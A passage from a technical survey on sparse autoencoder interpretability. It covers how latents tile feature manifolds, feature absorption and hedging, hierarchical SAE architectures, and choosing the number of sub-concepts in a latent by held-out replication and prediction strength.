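A single latent fires quite differently in the three cases. Under capture, it fires over much of the manifold, and its strength changes smoothly with position. In the circle with three directions, each latent fires on two thirds of the circle. The latent's concept is closer to a coordinate than to a list of separate concepts, but a clustering method would cut this arc into pieces.

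When an SAE shatters a manifold, the resulting latents look simple. One might fire only from Tuesday morning to early afternoon, and its activations would form one small cluster, with no reason to split it. The likely mistake is to treat the edges of that stretch as meaningful. Another SAE might put the boundary at noon, and neither boundary would be evidence that the model has a separate concept for the stretch.

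Dilution is the hardest case, because a latent can fire on several distant stretches of the curve and overlap with other latents on each. Many of the latents that Bhalla and colleagues found on the curve of years responded to the last digit, so they fired on every tenth year, while others responded to the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 would fire on 1987, 1997 and 2007. Clustering its firings by position on the curve could give one group per decade, although "years ending in 7" describes them all. The groups would pass a test against chance and would replicate, so whether the latent is read as one concept or several depends on the axis along which its firings are compared.

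Before splitting a latent, researchers should look at the latents that cover neighbouring stretches. If those latents continue the same range, researchers should give the group a shared label, such as "time of day", and describe each latent only by its rough position in that range.

### Finding the group from co-activation

Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar decoder directions, but this can miss members of a tiling, because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions and the coordinates of a captured manifold may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents fire together. Simply counting how often they do so is misleading, because two topics may often appear in the same texts, and a latent that fires on nearly everything will co-occur with every other latent.

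They therefore fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let s_i be +1 if latent i fires and −1 if it doesn't. The model gives each pattern of firing the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big)$$

The number h_i accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling J_ij measures the link between latents i and j that remains after controlling for all the others. The two tend to fire together when J_ij is positive and to exclude each other when it is negative.

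The signs of the couplings within a group G indicate how the SAE represents the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues average them over all pairs:

$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}} \sum_{a<b} \operatorname{sign}(J_{ab})$$

A small group with ρ near +1 indicates capture, since its latents fire together. A large group with ρ near −1 indicates shattering, and a large group with mixed signs indicates dilution. The method finds these groups by searching for sets of latents with strong couplings, whether positive or negative.

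On the artificial data, the couplings separated the manifolds most cleanly with 8 to 16 active latents. For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and the conditional probability of firing together separated the three concepts best, while decoder similarity and ordinary correlation failed. Applied to a full SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had specified, which tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

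Nine latents are too few to establish which measure is best in general. One could also run random groups through the same steps, as Levinson did for triangles, to check how often they look like smooth curves. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround, because in a diluted SAE the couplings are mixed and the groups are hard to separate.

### Whether tiling crowds out other concepts

If a common manifold can absorb dozens of latents, fewer remain for everything else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a budgeting problem. An SAE with N latents assigns n_i of them to feature i, which occurs with frequency p_i, so as to minimise

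$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

L_i(n_i) is the loss that remains on feature i when n_i latents represent it. One latent is enough for a discrete feature, but additional latents may keep reducing the loss on a manifold. In the model, the loss on a manifold is L(n) = n^(−β), which falls slowly when β is small. Feature frequencies also follow a power law, with p_i proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so features quickly become rare as i increases when α is large.

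The outcome depends on which exponent is larger. If β is greater than α, the number of features that the SAE discovers grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, for example, an SAE with ten times as many latents would learn only about 6.8 times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, so about 97 million latents were used on the manifold.

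Real SAEs may not behave this badly. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile the shapes, and the loss soon stopped improving. The weekday ring in GPT-2 has this kind of variation. Engels and colleagues found that its largest axis is an intensity that changes the ring's radius, so the full shape is more like a cone. But the Llama results show that SAEs do spread real manifolds over more latents than they need. Michaud and colleagues leave open how far this continues as dictionaries grow, because nobody has measured α or β for a real model.

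### Learning subspaces instead of directions

A more direct remedy is to give the SAE multidimensional units. Block-sparse featurizers group latents into blocks and limit the number of active blocks instead of the number of active latents. All the latents in an active block can respond at once, so one block can represent a circle. Researchers have applied such methods to both visual concepts and text.

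Dalili and Mahdavi's version, the subspace-aware SAE or SASA, gives each group g an encoder matrix E_g and a decoder matrix D_g. For an activation h, it computes the length of E_g h for every group, keeps the set T of the s groups with the largest values, and adds up their contributions:

$$\hat h = \sum_{g \in T} D_g E_g h$$

Another penalty shrinks dimensions that a group doesn't need. In an idealised setting with a single feature, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution uses one group for the whole feature. The proof doesn't cover activations that combine several features, so the experiments have to show whether the method works there.

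They trained SASA on layer 7 of GPT-2 small with 4,096 groups of six latents, 20 of them active per token. They compared it with three kinds of ordinary SAE that had the same total of 24,576 decoder directions. The table gives the best ordinary SAE result for each measure.

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Absorption in concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
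| Correct prediction of the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Label score | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The first row compares the language model's predictions from reconstructed activations with its normal predictions. The second measures how much other units represent a family, such as weekdays, when the family's main units respond weakly or not at all. For the third, Dalili and Mahdavi chose units that detect a family and trained a classifier on those units alone to identify which member was present, such as Tuesday.

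The clearest gain is in keeping a family together. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups from six latents to two, absorption in the families rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, which suggests that the larger groups account for most of the improvement. The result for predicting members is harder to interpret, because selecting ordinary latents by how well they detect the whole family favours those that respond to every weekday alike and may leave out a latent that fires only on Tuesday. An ordinary SAE may therefore contain more information about individual days than 68.9% suggests.

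SASA falls 1.3 percentage points short of perfect preservation, compared with 0.3 for the best ordinary SAE, and its groups are harder to describe with one label. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its six-dimensional space. Someone labeling this group must still decide whether it represents one concept, "time expressions", or four, but they can see all the related variation in one place, which isn't possible with an ordinary latent.

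### Whether the manifolds are made of separate features

Peng and colleagues explain these shapes differently. Under their theory of a fixed set of basic features, a manifold can arise simply because some of those features tend to be active together, even if their directions are unrelated.

A small example shows how this can happen. Give each weekday a feature with its own direction, and make all seven directions perpendicular. At noon on Monday only the Monday feature is active. As the time moves towards noon on Tuesday, the Monday feature fades and the Tuesday feature grows:

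$$h = (1-s)\,a_{\text{Mon}} + s\,a_{\text{Tue}}, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The same happens between each of the other pairs of neighbouring days. At most two features are active at a time, but the activations form a closed loop. If times are spread evenly over the week, the days form a ring in the right order along the two main axes of variation, which account for about 48% of the variance. Without the overlap between neighbours, all seven days would be equally far apart, and the distances between them would not indicate their order.

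Peng and colleagues report two findings in support of their account, but both also fit the rival account. The first is that small sets of SAE features recover the manifolds for dates and for colours written as hex codes, such as #FFA500 for orange. A tiled manifold can also be rebuilt from a small set of latents. The second is that the colour features also respond to the same colours in ordinary text and in images. If a model uses one colour manifold for text and images, each tile will respond to both.

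Counting dimensions alone wouldn't distinguish the two accounts. In the weekday example, 52% of the variance lies outside the plane of the ring. A flat circle would have none there, but a real manifold can curve through extra dimensions.

A better test is to see where the latents fall on a concept with no natural divisions, such as hue or temperature. Weekdays are unsuitable because their seven positions are the same for every SAE. If the model has separate colour features, SAEs trained with different random seeds and on different texts should place their latents at the same hues, whereas if it has one continuous manifold, the hues should vary between SAEs, apart from any preference for colours common in the training text.

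Another test is to increase the dictionary size. If there is a fixed set of features, the number of latents should level off once the SAE has learned them all. On a continuous manifold, more latents would keep reducing the error, at least until the gain became too small to matter. Both tests need several sparsity settings, because an SAE that can use too few latents at once may merge basic features or tile a shape that it could otherwise capture.

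The evidence for fixed features is mixed. Bhalla and colleagues found poor alignment between the decoder directions of different SAEs, which counts against fixed features, but the SAEs differed in design and sparsity as well as in training. Features persist across dictionary sizes, which counts in favour, but that result concerns whole dictionaries rather than the latents of one manifold. The answer affects how to label a latent that fires from orange to yellow. If the model has separate features for the two colours, a large enough SAE should isolate them, and two labels would be right. If the model has one continuous range of hues, a larger SAE will only divide the range more finely, and the latent is better described by the hues at which it starts and stops firing.

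## General and specific concepts in the same latent

A latent can also cover a general concept along with its special cases, as with news media and Reuters. The special case (the child) never occurs without the general concept (the parent).

The child's examples may form a cluster among the parent latent's activations, or they may be missing because of feature absorption. Reading the examples that activate the parent won't reveal this gap, since the missing cases aren't among them.

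### Why a sparsity penalty favours absorption

A case with one parent and one child shows how the hole arises. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length one. Suppose 20% of inputs contain only the parent and have activation p, 5% contain both and have activation p + c, and the rest contain neither. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct all of these perfectly in more than one way. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a family of solutions indexed by a number δ between 0 and 1:

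$$w_1 = p - \delta c, \qquad w_2 = c \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

$$d_1 = p, \qquad d_2 = c + \delta p \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

With δ = 0, each latent stands for one concept, and both fire with strength 1 on p + c. With δ = 1, the first latent's score on p + c is ⟨p − c, p + c⟩ = 0, so it doesn't fire, and the second latent supplies both directions by itself. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the average total activation is

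$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (2 - \delta)$$

which falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ goes from 0 to 1. A penalty proportional to total activation therefore favours full absorption. The formula overstates the saving somewhat, because p + c has length √2 and many SAEs keep decoder directions at length one. The second latent then has to fire at 1.41 instead of 1, and the average is 0.27, which is still below 0.30.

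After absorption, the parent latent's encoder detects "parent without child", although its decoder direction is still purely the parent's. The child latent's encoder detects the child, but its decoder direction contains both concepts. Clustering either latent's firings would not reveal this, because the parent latent no longer fires on the child and the child latent's firings form a single group.

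Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a four-latent SAE trained on four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but it learned the absorbed solution when one feature occurred only alongside another, with the same frequencies as above.

Less tidy data produced partial absorption. When the parent's strength varied slightly, the parent latent fired at 1.00 on the parent alone but at only 0.22 when the child was also present. When 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent, the parent latent fired at 0.67 on the two together. Examples containing the child can therefore be among the parent latent's weakest activations, and a sample of the strongest would miss them.

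### Missing cases in real SAEs

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. They trained probes on Gemma 2 2B to detect each letter, then found the SAE latents that best matched them. In one layer-3 SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of firings that are correct, was 0.81 out of 1.

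However, latent 6510 did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of that word, fired instead. Its decoder direction was about a fifth as well aligned with the S probe as latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers took the probe's direction out of latent 1085, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from a latent that would naturally be labelled "short".

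They counted a case as absorption if the probe correctly identified the letter, none of the main letter latents fired, and another latent, aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect than the rest. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents together absorb the letter.

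First letters may be an unusually bad case, though. Every word has a fixed first letter, so a latent for any single word is a child of some letter. A concept like news media has far fewer children that always imply it, so these rates may not apply to it.

Feature splitting can also be harmless. In another SAE, one latent fired on words starting with lowercase "l" and another on words starting with capital "L". Together they covered the letter, and both were easy to find and label. Absorption is worse because the main latent appears to cover the whole concept but has exceptions that nobody would guess from its label.

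### Feature hedging in small dictionaries

When a dictionary has too few latents, training can instead mix a specific concept into the latent for a general one. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied an SAE with only one latent, trained on a parent and child with the same frequencies as above. Ideally, the latent would point along p alone, but this leaves c unreconstructed in 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. Pointing along p + 0.24c reduces the error to about 0.038, so training favors that direction. In the experiment, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the latent already fired on all of these inputs.

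A hedged latent fires on the right inputs, but more strongly when the child is present. In this example, if the encoder and decoder point the same way, it fires at 0.97 on the parent alone and at 1.20 when both are present. A cluster of child examples among a latent's strongest activations is therefore a sign of hedging, and a cluster among its weakest is a sign of partial absorption. Neither sign is conclusive, since a Reuters dispatch may activate the latent more strongly only because it is a clearer example of news media than a passing mention of a magazine.

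Hedging can also mix two features that tend to occur together but have no strict hierarchy. If the features are negatively correlated instead, the latent for the first picks up a negative amount of the second.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing the training. If an old latent had been representing a concept that had no latent of its own, it should lose that concept's direction once the concept has one. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along random directions. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a new latent learned to detect style-sheet code in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction detected "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

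Hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but remained above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. Random directions are a lenient baseline, though, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. The new latents and any changes in the old ones would therefore overlap somewhat even without hedging. This makes the steep decline with size more convincing evidence of hedging than the nonzero result at the largest size.

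### Matryoshka SAEs

Shrinking a dictionary to reduce absorption thus increases hedging. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to avoid absorption without giving up a large dictionary. They put the latents in a fixed order and require several nested groups, each starting from the first latent, to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Leaving out sparsity terms, the loss is

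$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \beta_m\, \lVert h - \hat h_m \rVert^2$$

where ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents and β_m is the weight of that group, which is 1 in the standard version. The smallest group has to cover everything with few latents, so it tends to learn general concepts.

As a result, holes increase the inner group's error. Suppose the parent latent is in the inner group and the child latent is outside it. If the parent latent fires on p + c, the inner group reconstructs p but not c, and its squared error is 1. If absorption has switched the parent latent off, the inner group reconstructs neither direction, and the error is 2.

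The inner group of a Matryoshka SAE is a very small SAE, so it hedges. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the inner groups less weight, since hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts some. In an artificial case with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 made the two effects nearly cancel. For Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used five groups of 128 to 32,768 latents and multiplied the weight by a constant at each step inwards. With a constant of about 0.75, the SAE did better than both the standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on several benchmarks. They also showed that one weight can't always balance the two effects for every family of concepts.

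### Latents with their own sub-dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE arranges latents by level but doesn't record which child belongs to which parent. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build that link in by giving every top-level latent a small dictionary of its own:

$$\hat h = \sum_{j \in T} \Big( z_j\, d_j + U_j\, g_j(V_j h) \Big)$$

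Here T is the set of active top-level latents, and z_j d_j is the usual contribution of latent j. The matrix V_j projects the activation into a space of four or eight dimensions, where a small SAE g_j activates one of 16 or 64 sublatents, and U_j maps the result back. A sublatent can contribute only when its parent latent is active. The design follows earlier evidence that models represent "corgi" as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs.

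Muchane and colleagues trained this SAE on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. One top-level latent covers marriage, with sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. The hierarchical SAEs showed less absorption on the first-letter test than ordinary ones. They also used more similar latents for the same sentence in different languages. Two sets of eight active latents can differ by at most 16, and the English and French sets differed by 8.4 on average, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary SAE. The sublatents also add capacity, so the hierarchy itself may not account for the whole improvement.

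These sublatents come close to a direct list of the sub-concepts inside a latent, but they don't show how many sub-concepts there are, because the researcher fixes the number of sublatents in advance, as with k-means. Only one sublatent can be active at a time, which suits alternatives better than overlapping properties. For example, a latent for airports had sublatents for US airports, airport size and the word "airport", and a sentence about the size of a US airport fits all three.

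### Tree SAE and its plots of child directions

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the latents in one dictionary but assigns each child latent to a parent. A child can fire only when its parent does, so it can't switch its parent off. During training, the method periodically moves unused children to parents that still have large reconstruction errors.

They argue for a new method by first showing that an existing way of finding parents and children in an ordinary SAE can produce nonsense. Others look for a latent that fires whenever another one does, a condition the paper calls activation coverage. One latent in the paper's SAE fires on expressions of time such as "today" and "morning". It also fires weakly wherever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fires, so activation coverage makes the political latent its child. A latent that fires on a fifth of all tokens can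 acquire many unrelated children in the same way.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to detect the child's firings and take its direction d* as the true direction of the child's concept. The score for a parent–child pair is

$$S = \min\big(\langle d^*, d_{\text{child}}\rangle,\; \langle d^*, d_{\text{parent}}\rangle\big)$$

so both decoder directions must point partly along d*. The political latent does poorly on this score, because the time latent's direction has little to do with party names. The second condition isn't enough by itself either. A latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" was better aligned with the probe for a "Monday" latent than the time latent was, but it isn't the more general concept.

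On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs with 24,576 latents produced substantially more pairs that met both conditions than Matryoshka or ordinary SAEs. This comparison favours Tree SAEs because their structure enforces the first condition and their loss encourages the second. They did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and they reconstructed activations better. Their main drawback is that many of their latents never fire.

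Cao and colleagues also plotted the children within individual parents, which is close to looking for sub-concepts in one latent. For each parent, they took activations on which its children fired, projected them onto the two axes of greatest variance, and drew each child's encoder vector in the same plane. In two of the three examples, the vectors pointed towards their children's clusters. In the third, the vector for latent 19497 pointed the opposite way. Cao and colleagues attribute such cases to children that fire on the same tokens, or to axes that don't separate the children.

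The second explanation is plausible, because a latent fires only when its encoder gives the activation a positive score. The encoder of latent 19497 must give higher scores to the inputs on which it fires across all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, even if it appears not to in the two plotted dimensions. But this also makes the two successful plots less impressive, because the encoder determines which activations count as the child's, and this guarantees some agreement between the vector and the cluster. A more demanding test would use human labels for the children and choose the axes using separate documents.

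### The dispute over splitting

All these methods assume that the levels exist in the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs of different sizes simply describe activations at different levels of detail. They conclude that no single dictionary size provides a canonical set of units, which would have to be unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be broken down further).

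Their first method, stitching, was to insert latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and check whether the reconstruction improved. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Inserting a latent usually improved the reconstruction if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Compared with the 768-latent SAE, the 1,536-latent SAE had 657 such latents, including one for "make sure", so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

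Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents from smaller SAEs. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for each object. With nine latents, it can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one is active for each object. Training for sparsity favours using nine latents, even though they add no information.

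To test for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent SAE, an approach that Levinson later turned into a training penalty. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 parts. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Many of the latents thus have recognisable parts, but the parts explain only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

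Peng and colleagues defend the opposite view with a result they call the recovery principle. Suppose activations really are sparse sums of a fixed set of basic features, numbered from most to least common, and p_i is how often feature i occurs. If the data are varied enough and the SAE allows the right number of active latents, a well-trained SAE with m latents recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

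where C is a constant. The right-hand side shrinks as m grows, so the list of guaranteed features can only get longer. The guarantee is weak, however. If frequencies fall in proportion to 1/i², making the SAE four times as large only about doubles the number of guaranteed features.

The measurements are more encouraging than the theorem. When Peng and colleagues compared decoder directions, about 70% of the latents in their 4,096-latent SAEs for two text-embedding models had a match in every larger SAE. When they compared firings instead, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. This is consistent with the stitching result, because most of a small dictionary can survive in a larger one even if many of the larger one's latents are new.

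The disagreement is sharper for parents and children. Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough SAE has latents that match the firings of both, whereas *A is for Absorption* proves that absorption lowers the loss. The two proofs make different assumptions. The absorption proof assumes that parent and child are equally strong, so the parent latent's activation can fall to zero on p + c without any error. If the child is sometimes much stronger than the parent, zero error would require a negative activation, which an SAE can't produce. Peng and colleagues also limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their total activation. If the limit leaves room for both parent and child, absorption doesn't lower the loss.

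Their theory predicts that a parent can disappear as the dictionary grows and return when the dictionary grows further. The table shows how often the latent that best matched the prefix "a" fired on inputs with each of four two-letter prefixes.

| Prefix | 512 latents | 2,048 latents | 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ah | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ab | 96% | 24% | 95% |
| ap | 88% | 34% | 93% |
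| as | 99% | 39% | 98% |

In the middle column, separate latents had replaced the parent on most inputs with "ab", "ap" and "as". At 131,072 latents, the parent reappeared and the children still had their own latents. Across hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, average recovery at every level was also highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

Those were also the only two sizes with 128 active latents per input; the smaller SAEs had 32 or 64. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller SAEs' limit to 128, the dip for "a" disappeared. The parent's return may therefore be due more to the number of active latents than to dictionary size.

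This could also explain some of the results from Leask and colleagues. Their SAEs ranged from 3,072 to 98,304 latents, but all had about 42 to 44 active latents per token. Under the theory of Peng and colleagues, combined latents form because that number is kept low. But *A is for Absorption* found that when the number is raised, letter latents fire on more wrong words.

Each side can also describe the other's dictionary as a mixture of elements from its own. Leask and colleagues built latents of a large SAE from parts that resemble the latents of a small one. Peng and colleagues did the reverse. Their 4,096-latent SAE has a latent that fires on "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and they wrote it as a mixture of latents from their largest SAE, which separate these meanings. Both decompositions can succeed when the two dictionaries describe the same activations,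 so neither shows which units are basic.

Persistence across SAE sizes is better evidence, and it favours basic features, at least in embedding models. Embedding models compress a whole text into one vector, whereas latent 52496 is computed at a single token inside a language model. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on the residual stream next. Until someone does that with more active latents at larger sizes, a child that appears in only one SAE is weak evidence of a separate concept in the model.

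### Reporting a tree

The number of concepts in a nested latent depends on the level of detail, so researchers should report the whole tree of concepts and say which level a given use requires.

A report on such a latent should give each branch's label, its share of the latent's firings, and the latent's recall on it. Recall is needed because a special case with few firings may be rare or may have been absorbed by another latent. It has to be measured on examples from outside the activating set, such as a list of news agencies or the positives of a probe. If recall is low, the report should name any other latent that fires on that branch. For the 2,048-latent SAE in the table, the entry for the "ab" branch would give a recall of 24% and note that another latent fires on 87% of those inputs. The report should also give the dictionary size and the number of active latents, since both can change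 which inputs the latent misses.

Some firings won't belong to any child concept. For example, a mention of a small local newspaper can stay under "news media" without a branch of its own. Forcing it into the nearest child would turn a general concept into a list of alternatives. Branches can also end at different depths.

Some variation doesn't form a tree. Blue squares are a special case of both blue things and squares, so putting colour above shape would be arbitrary. For a latent that fires on coloured shapes, a list of colours and a separate list of shapes describe the firings better than a tree with nine branches, one for each combination.

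## Choosing the number of sub-concepts by held-out replication

A researcher can always add another sub-concept, so choosing their number requires a rule for when to stop. A sensible rule is to add clusters only while separate sets of documents keep producing the same ones. For latent 52496, both halves of a corpus should yield a food group and a browser group. If a further division into login and tracking cookies appeared in only one half, that would be a reason to leave it out.

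Nobody seems to have published a study that chooses the number of clusters inside single SAE latents this way. The closest work is *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025), which clusters the image patches that most activate a neuron. It tries two to five clusters and keeps the number with the best silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. Most of the neurons it rated as polysemantic had two or three clusters. But the silhouette score is undefined for a single cluster, so the method could not have returned a count of one.

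*NeuronScope* (2026) and *DUNE* use HDBSCAN, a variant of the DBSCAN method described earlier, to set the number of clusters. NeuronScope found three clusters this way for one neuron in a Llama model. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) used held-out text to test whether groups of SAE latents still responded to nouns, verbs and other word classes, but did not look for clusters inside one latent. The evidence for held-out replication therefore comes mostly from simulations and genetics, and how well the method works on latents is unknown.

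### The procedure

Before looking at any results, the researcher should write down how to represent the firings, which clustering method to use, the largest k to try, the smallest acceptable cluster and the rule for choosing k. The rest goes as follows:

1. Set aside the latent's firings in a second corpus.
2. Divide the documents of the first corpus at random into two halves, keeping all firings from a document together.
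3. Cluster each half separately for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
4. Call one half the training half and the other the test half. Assign each test firing to the nearest training centroid, and score how well these assignments agree with the test half's own clusters. Then swap the halves.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for, say, 50 random divisions, and average the scores for each k.
6. Keep the largest k whose average score reaches the threshold, or k = 1 if no larger k does.
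7. Test that k once on the second corpus.

The assignment in step 4 has to suit the clustering method. Akhanli and Hennig note that assigning each point to the nearest centroid is right for k-means but wrong for methods that allow long or irregular clusters, whose points can lie far from the centre. For single linkage, which joins clusters through their closest members, they assign each point to the cluster of its nearest neighbour.

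The 50 divisions reuse the same documents, so the spread of their scores doesn't show how much the result would vary with new documents. Adding more divisions only makes the result depend less on how the documents happen to be split.

### Prediction strength

The usual score for step 4 comes from Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*. For each test cluster, it takes all pairs of members and finds the share that the training centroids also put together. The prediction strength is the lowest of these shares:

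$$\text{ps}(k) = \min_{1 \le j \le k}\; \frac{1}{n_j(n_j - 1)} \sum_{i \ne i' \in A_j} D_{ii'}$$

Here A_j is the jth cluster in the test half and n_j is its size. D_{ii'} is 1 if the training centroids assign firings i and i' to the same cluster, and 0 otherwise. Working with pairs avoids the need to match training clusters to test clusters. With k = 1 every pair stays together, so ps(1) is always 1.

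Suppose a test half has 1,000 contexts, which form clusters of 600 and 400. The training centroids divide the first cluster 570/30 and the second 380/20. The two shares are

$$\frac{570 \cdot 569 + 30 \cdot 29}{600 \cdot 599} \approx 0.90 \qquad\quad \frac{380 \cdot 379 + 20 \cdot 19}{400 \cdot 399} \approx 0.90$$

so ps(2) is about 0.90. At k = 3, one of the test clusters has 200 members, and the training centroids divide it 120/80:

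$$\frac{120 \cdot 119 + 80 \cdot 79}{200 \cdot 199} \approx 0.52$$

The score is the minimum across clusters, so the other two clusters can't raise it. Tibshirani and Walther recommend the largest k with a prediction strength above a threshold of 0.8 to 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, the researcher keeps k = 2, provided the score doesn't rise back above the threshold at higher k.

If a fraction *a* of a test cluster lands in one training cluster and the rest in another, the score is roughly *a*² + (1 − *a*)². A test cluster can therefore have up to about 11% of its members in the second training cluster and still meet a threshold of 0.8, or about 5% for a threshold of 0.9. An even split scores 0.5, so for k = 2 the useful range of the score starts at 0.5 instead of 0.

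In their simulations, Tibshirani and Walther added the standard error to the score before comparing it with 0.8. This makes noisy results more likely to pass, the opposite of what someone needs if they want good evidence before splitting a label. The table shows how many of 50 simulated data sets gave the right number of clusters, next to the results for the gap statistic with a uniform reference.

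| Simulated data | Prediction strength | Gap statistic |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster, 10 dimensions | 50 | 49 |
| Three clusters, 2 dimensions | 49 | 49 |
| Three clusters, 1,000 dimensions | 50 | 8 |
| Four overlapping clusters | 1 | 0 |
| Two elongated clusters, far apart | 27 | 0 |
| Two elongated clusters, close together | 7 | 0 |

The result in 1,000 dimensions is encouraging for work on activations, although neighbouring cluster centres in that test were 20 standard deviations apart. With four overlapping clusters, prediction strength usually returned one cluster. With two elongated clusters it often returned four, because k-means tends to form round clusters and cut each long one in half. The single cluster in the first row was an evenly filled cube, which has no long axis, so the table doesn't show what happens with a single elongated cluster.

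### When one group passes as two

A single elongated cloud can split in nearly the same place every time. When inputs follow one bell curve along a single axis, the k-means cut at k = 2 falls about 1.66/√n standard deviations from the true middle in a sample of n firings. With 1,000 firings in each half, the cuts from the two halves are typically 0.06 standard deviations apart. The strip between them holds about 5% of one cluster, so the prediction strength averages about 0.91.

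This is as high as the score in the worked example, even though the data have only one group. More data makes the problem worse, as the average rises from about 0.77 with 100 firings in each half to 0.91 with 1,000 and 0.97 with 10,000.

von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, explains why. Suppose k-means always found the best possible solution. As the sample grew, its clusters would become perfectly stable whenever a single solution was best, whether or not k was right. They would stay unstable only if several solutions tied, usually because the data were symmetric. A single bell curve has one best cut at k = 2 and one best set of cuts at every higher k. With enough firings, every k on the list would therefore pass the threshold, and the rule would return the largest.

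Tibshirani and Walther prove that, given enough data, prediction strength stays at or below 2/3 for every k above the true number, assuming round, well-separated clusters in at least two dimensions. A round cluster has no preferred direction, so the cuts found in the two halves of the data are at a random angle to each other. In two dimensions this gives an average score of 2/3, and in many dimensions, where random cuts are nearly perpendicular, it gives about 1/2. An elongated cloud has a preferred direction, so the proof doesn't cover it.

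K-means doesn't always find the best solution, and von Luxburg argues that this helps researchers detect when k is too large. If the data have two clear groups and k is 3, some runs split the first group and others split the second. But most researchers run k-means from many starting points and keep the best result, which removes most of this variation. Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, conclude that after this step, resampling is little help in choosing k for large data sets, so they add random noise to the points instead of drawing new samples.

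A simpler remedy is to run the whole procedure on null data that has one group and the same number of firings, elongation and skew as the real data. Step 6 then also requires the real score to exceed 95% of the null scores at the same k. With 1,000 firings in each half, two equally common bell curves with centres four standard deviations apart score about 0.99, well above the 0.91 for a single bell curve. The 0.90 in the worked example would pass if the null cloud were round, but not if nearly all its variation lay along one axis. So k = 2 in that example is provisional until the researcher has run this test.

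Von Luxburg reports that such corrections often made no difference in practice, but did not study this thoroughly. From the figures above, the correction seems to matter most for large, elongated activating sets.

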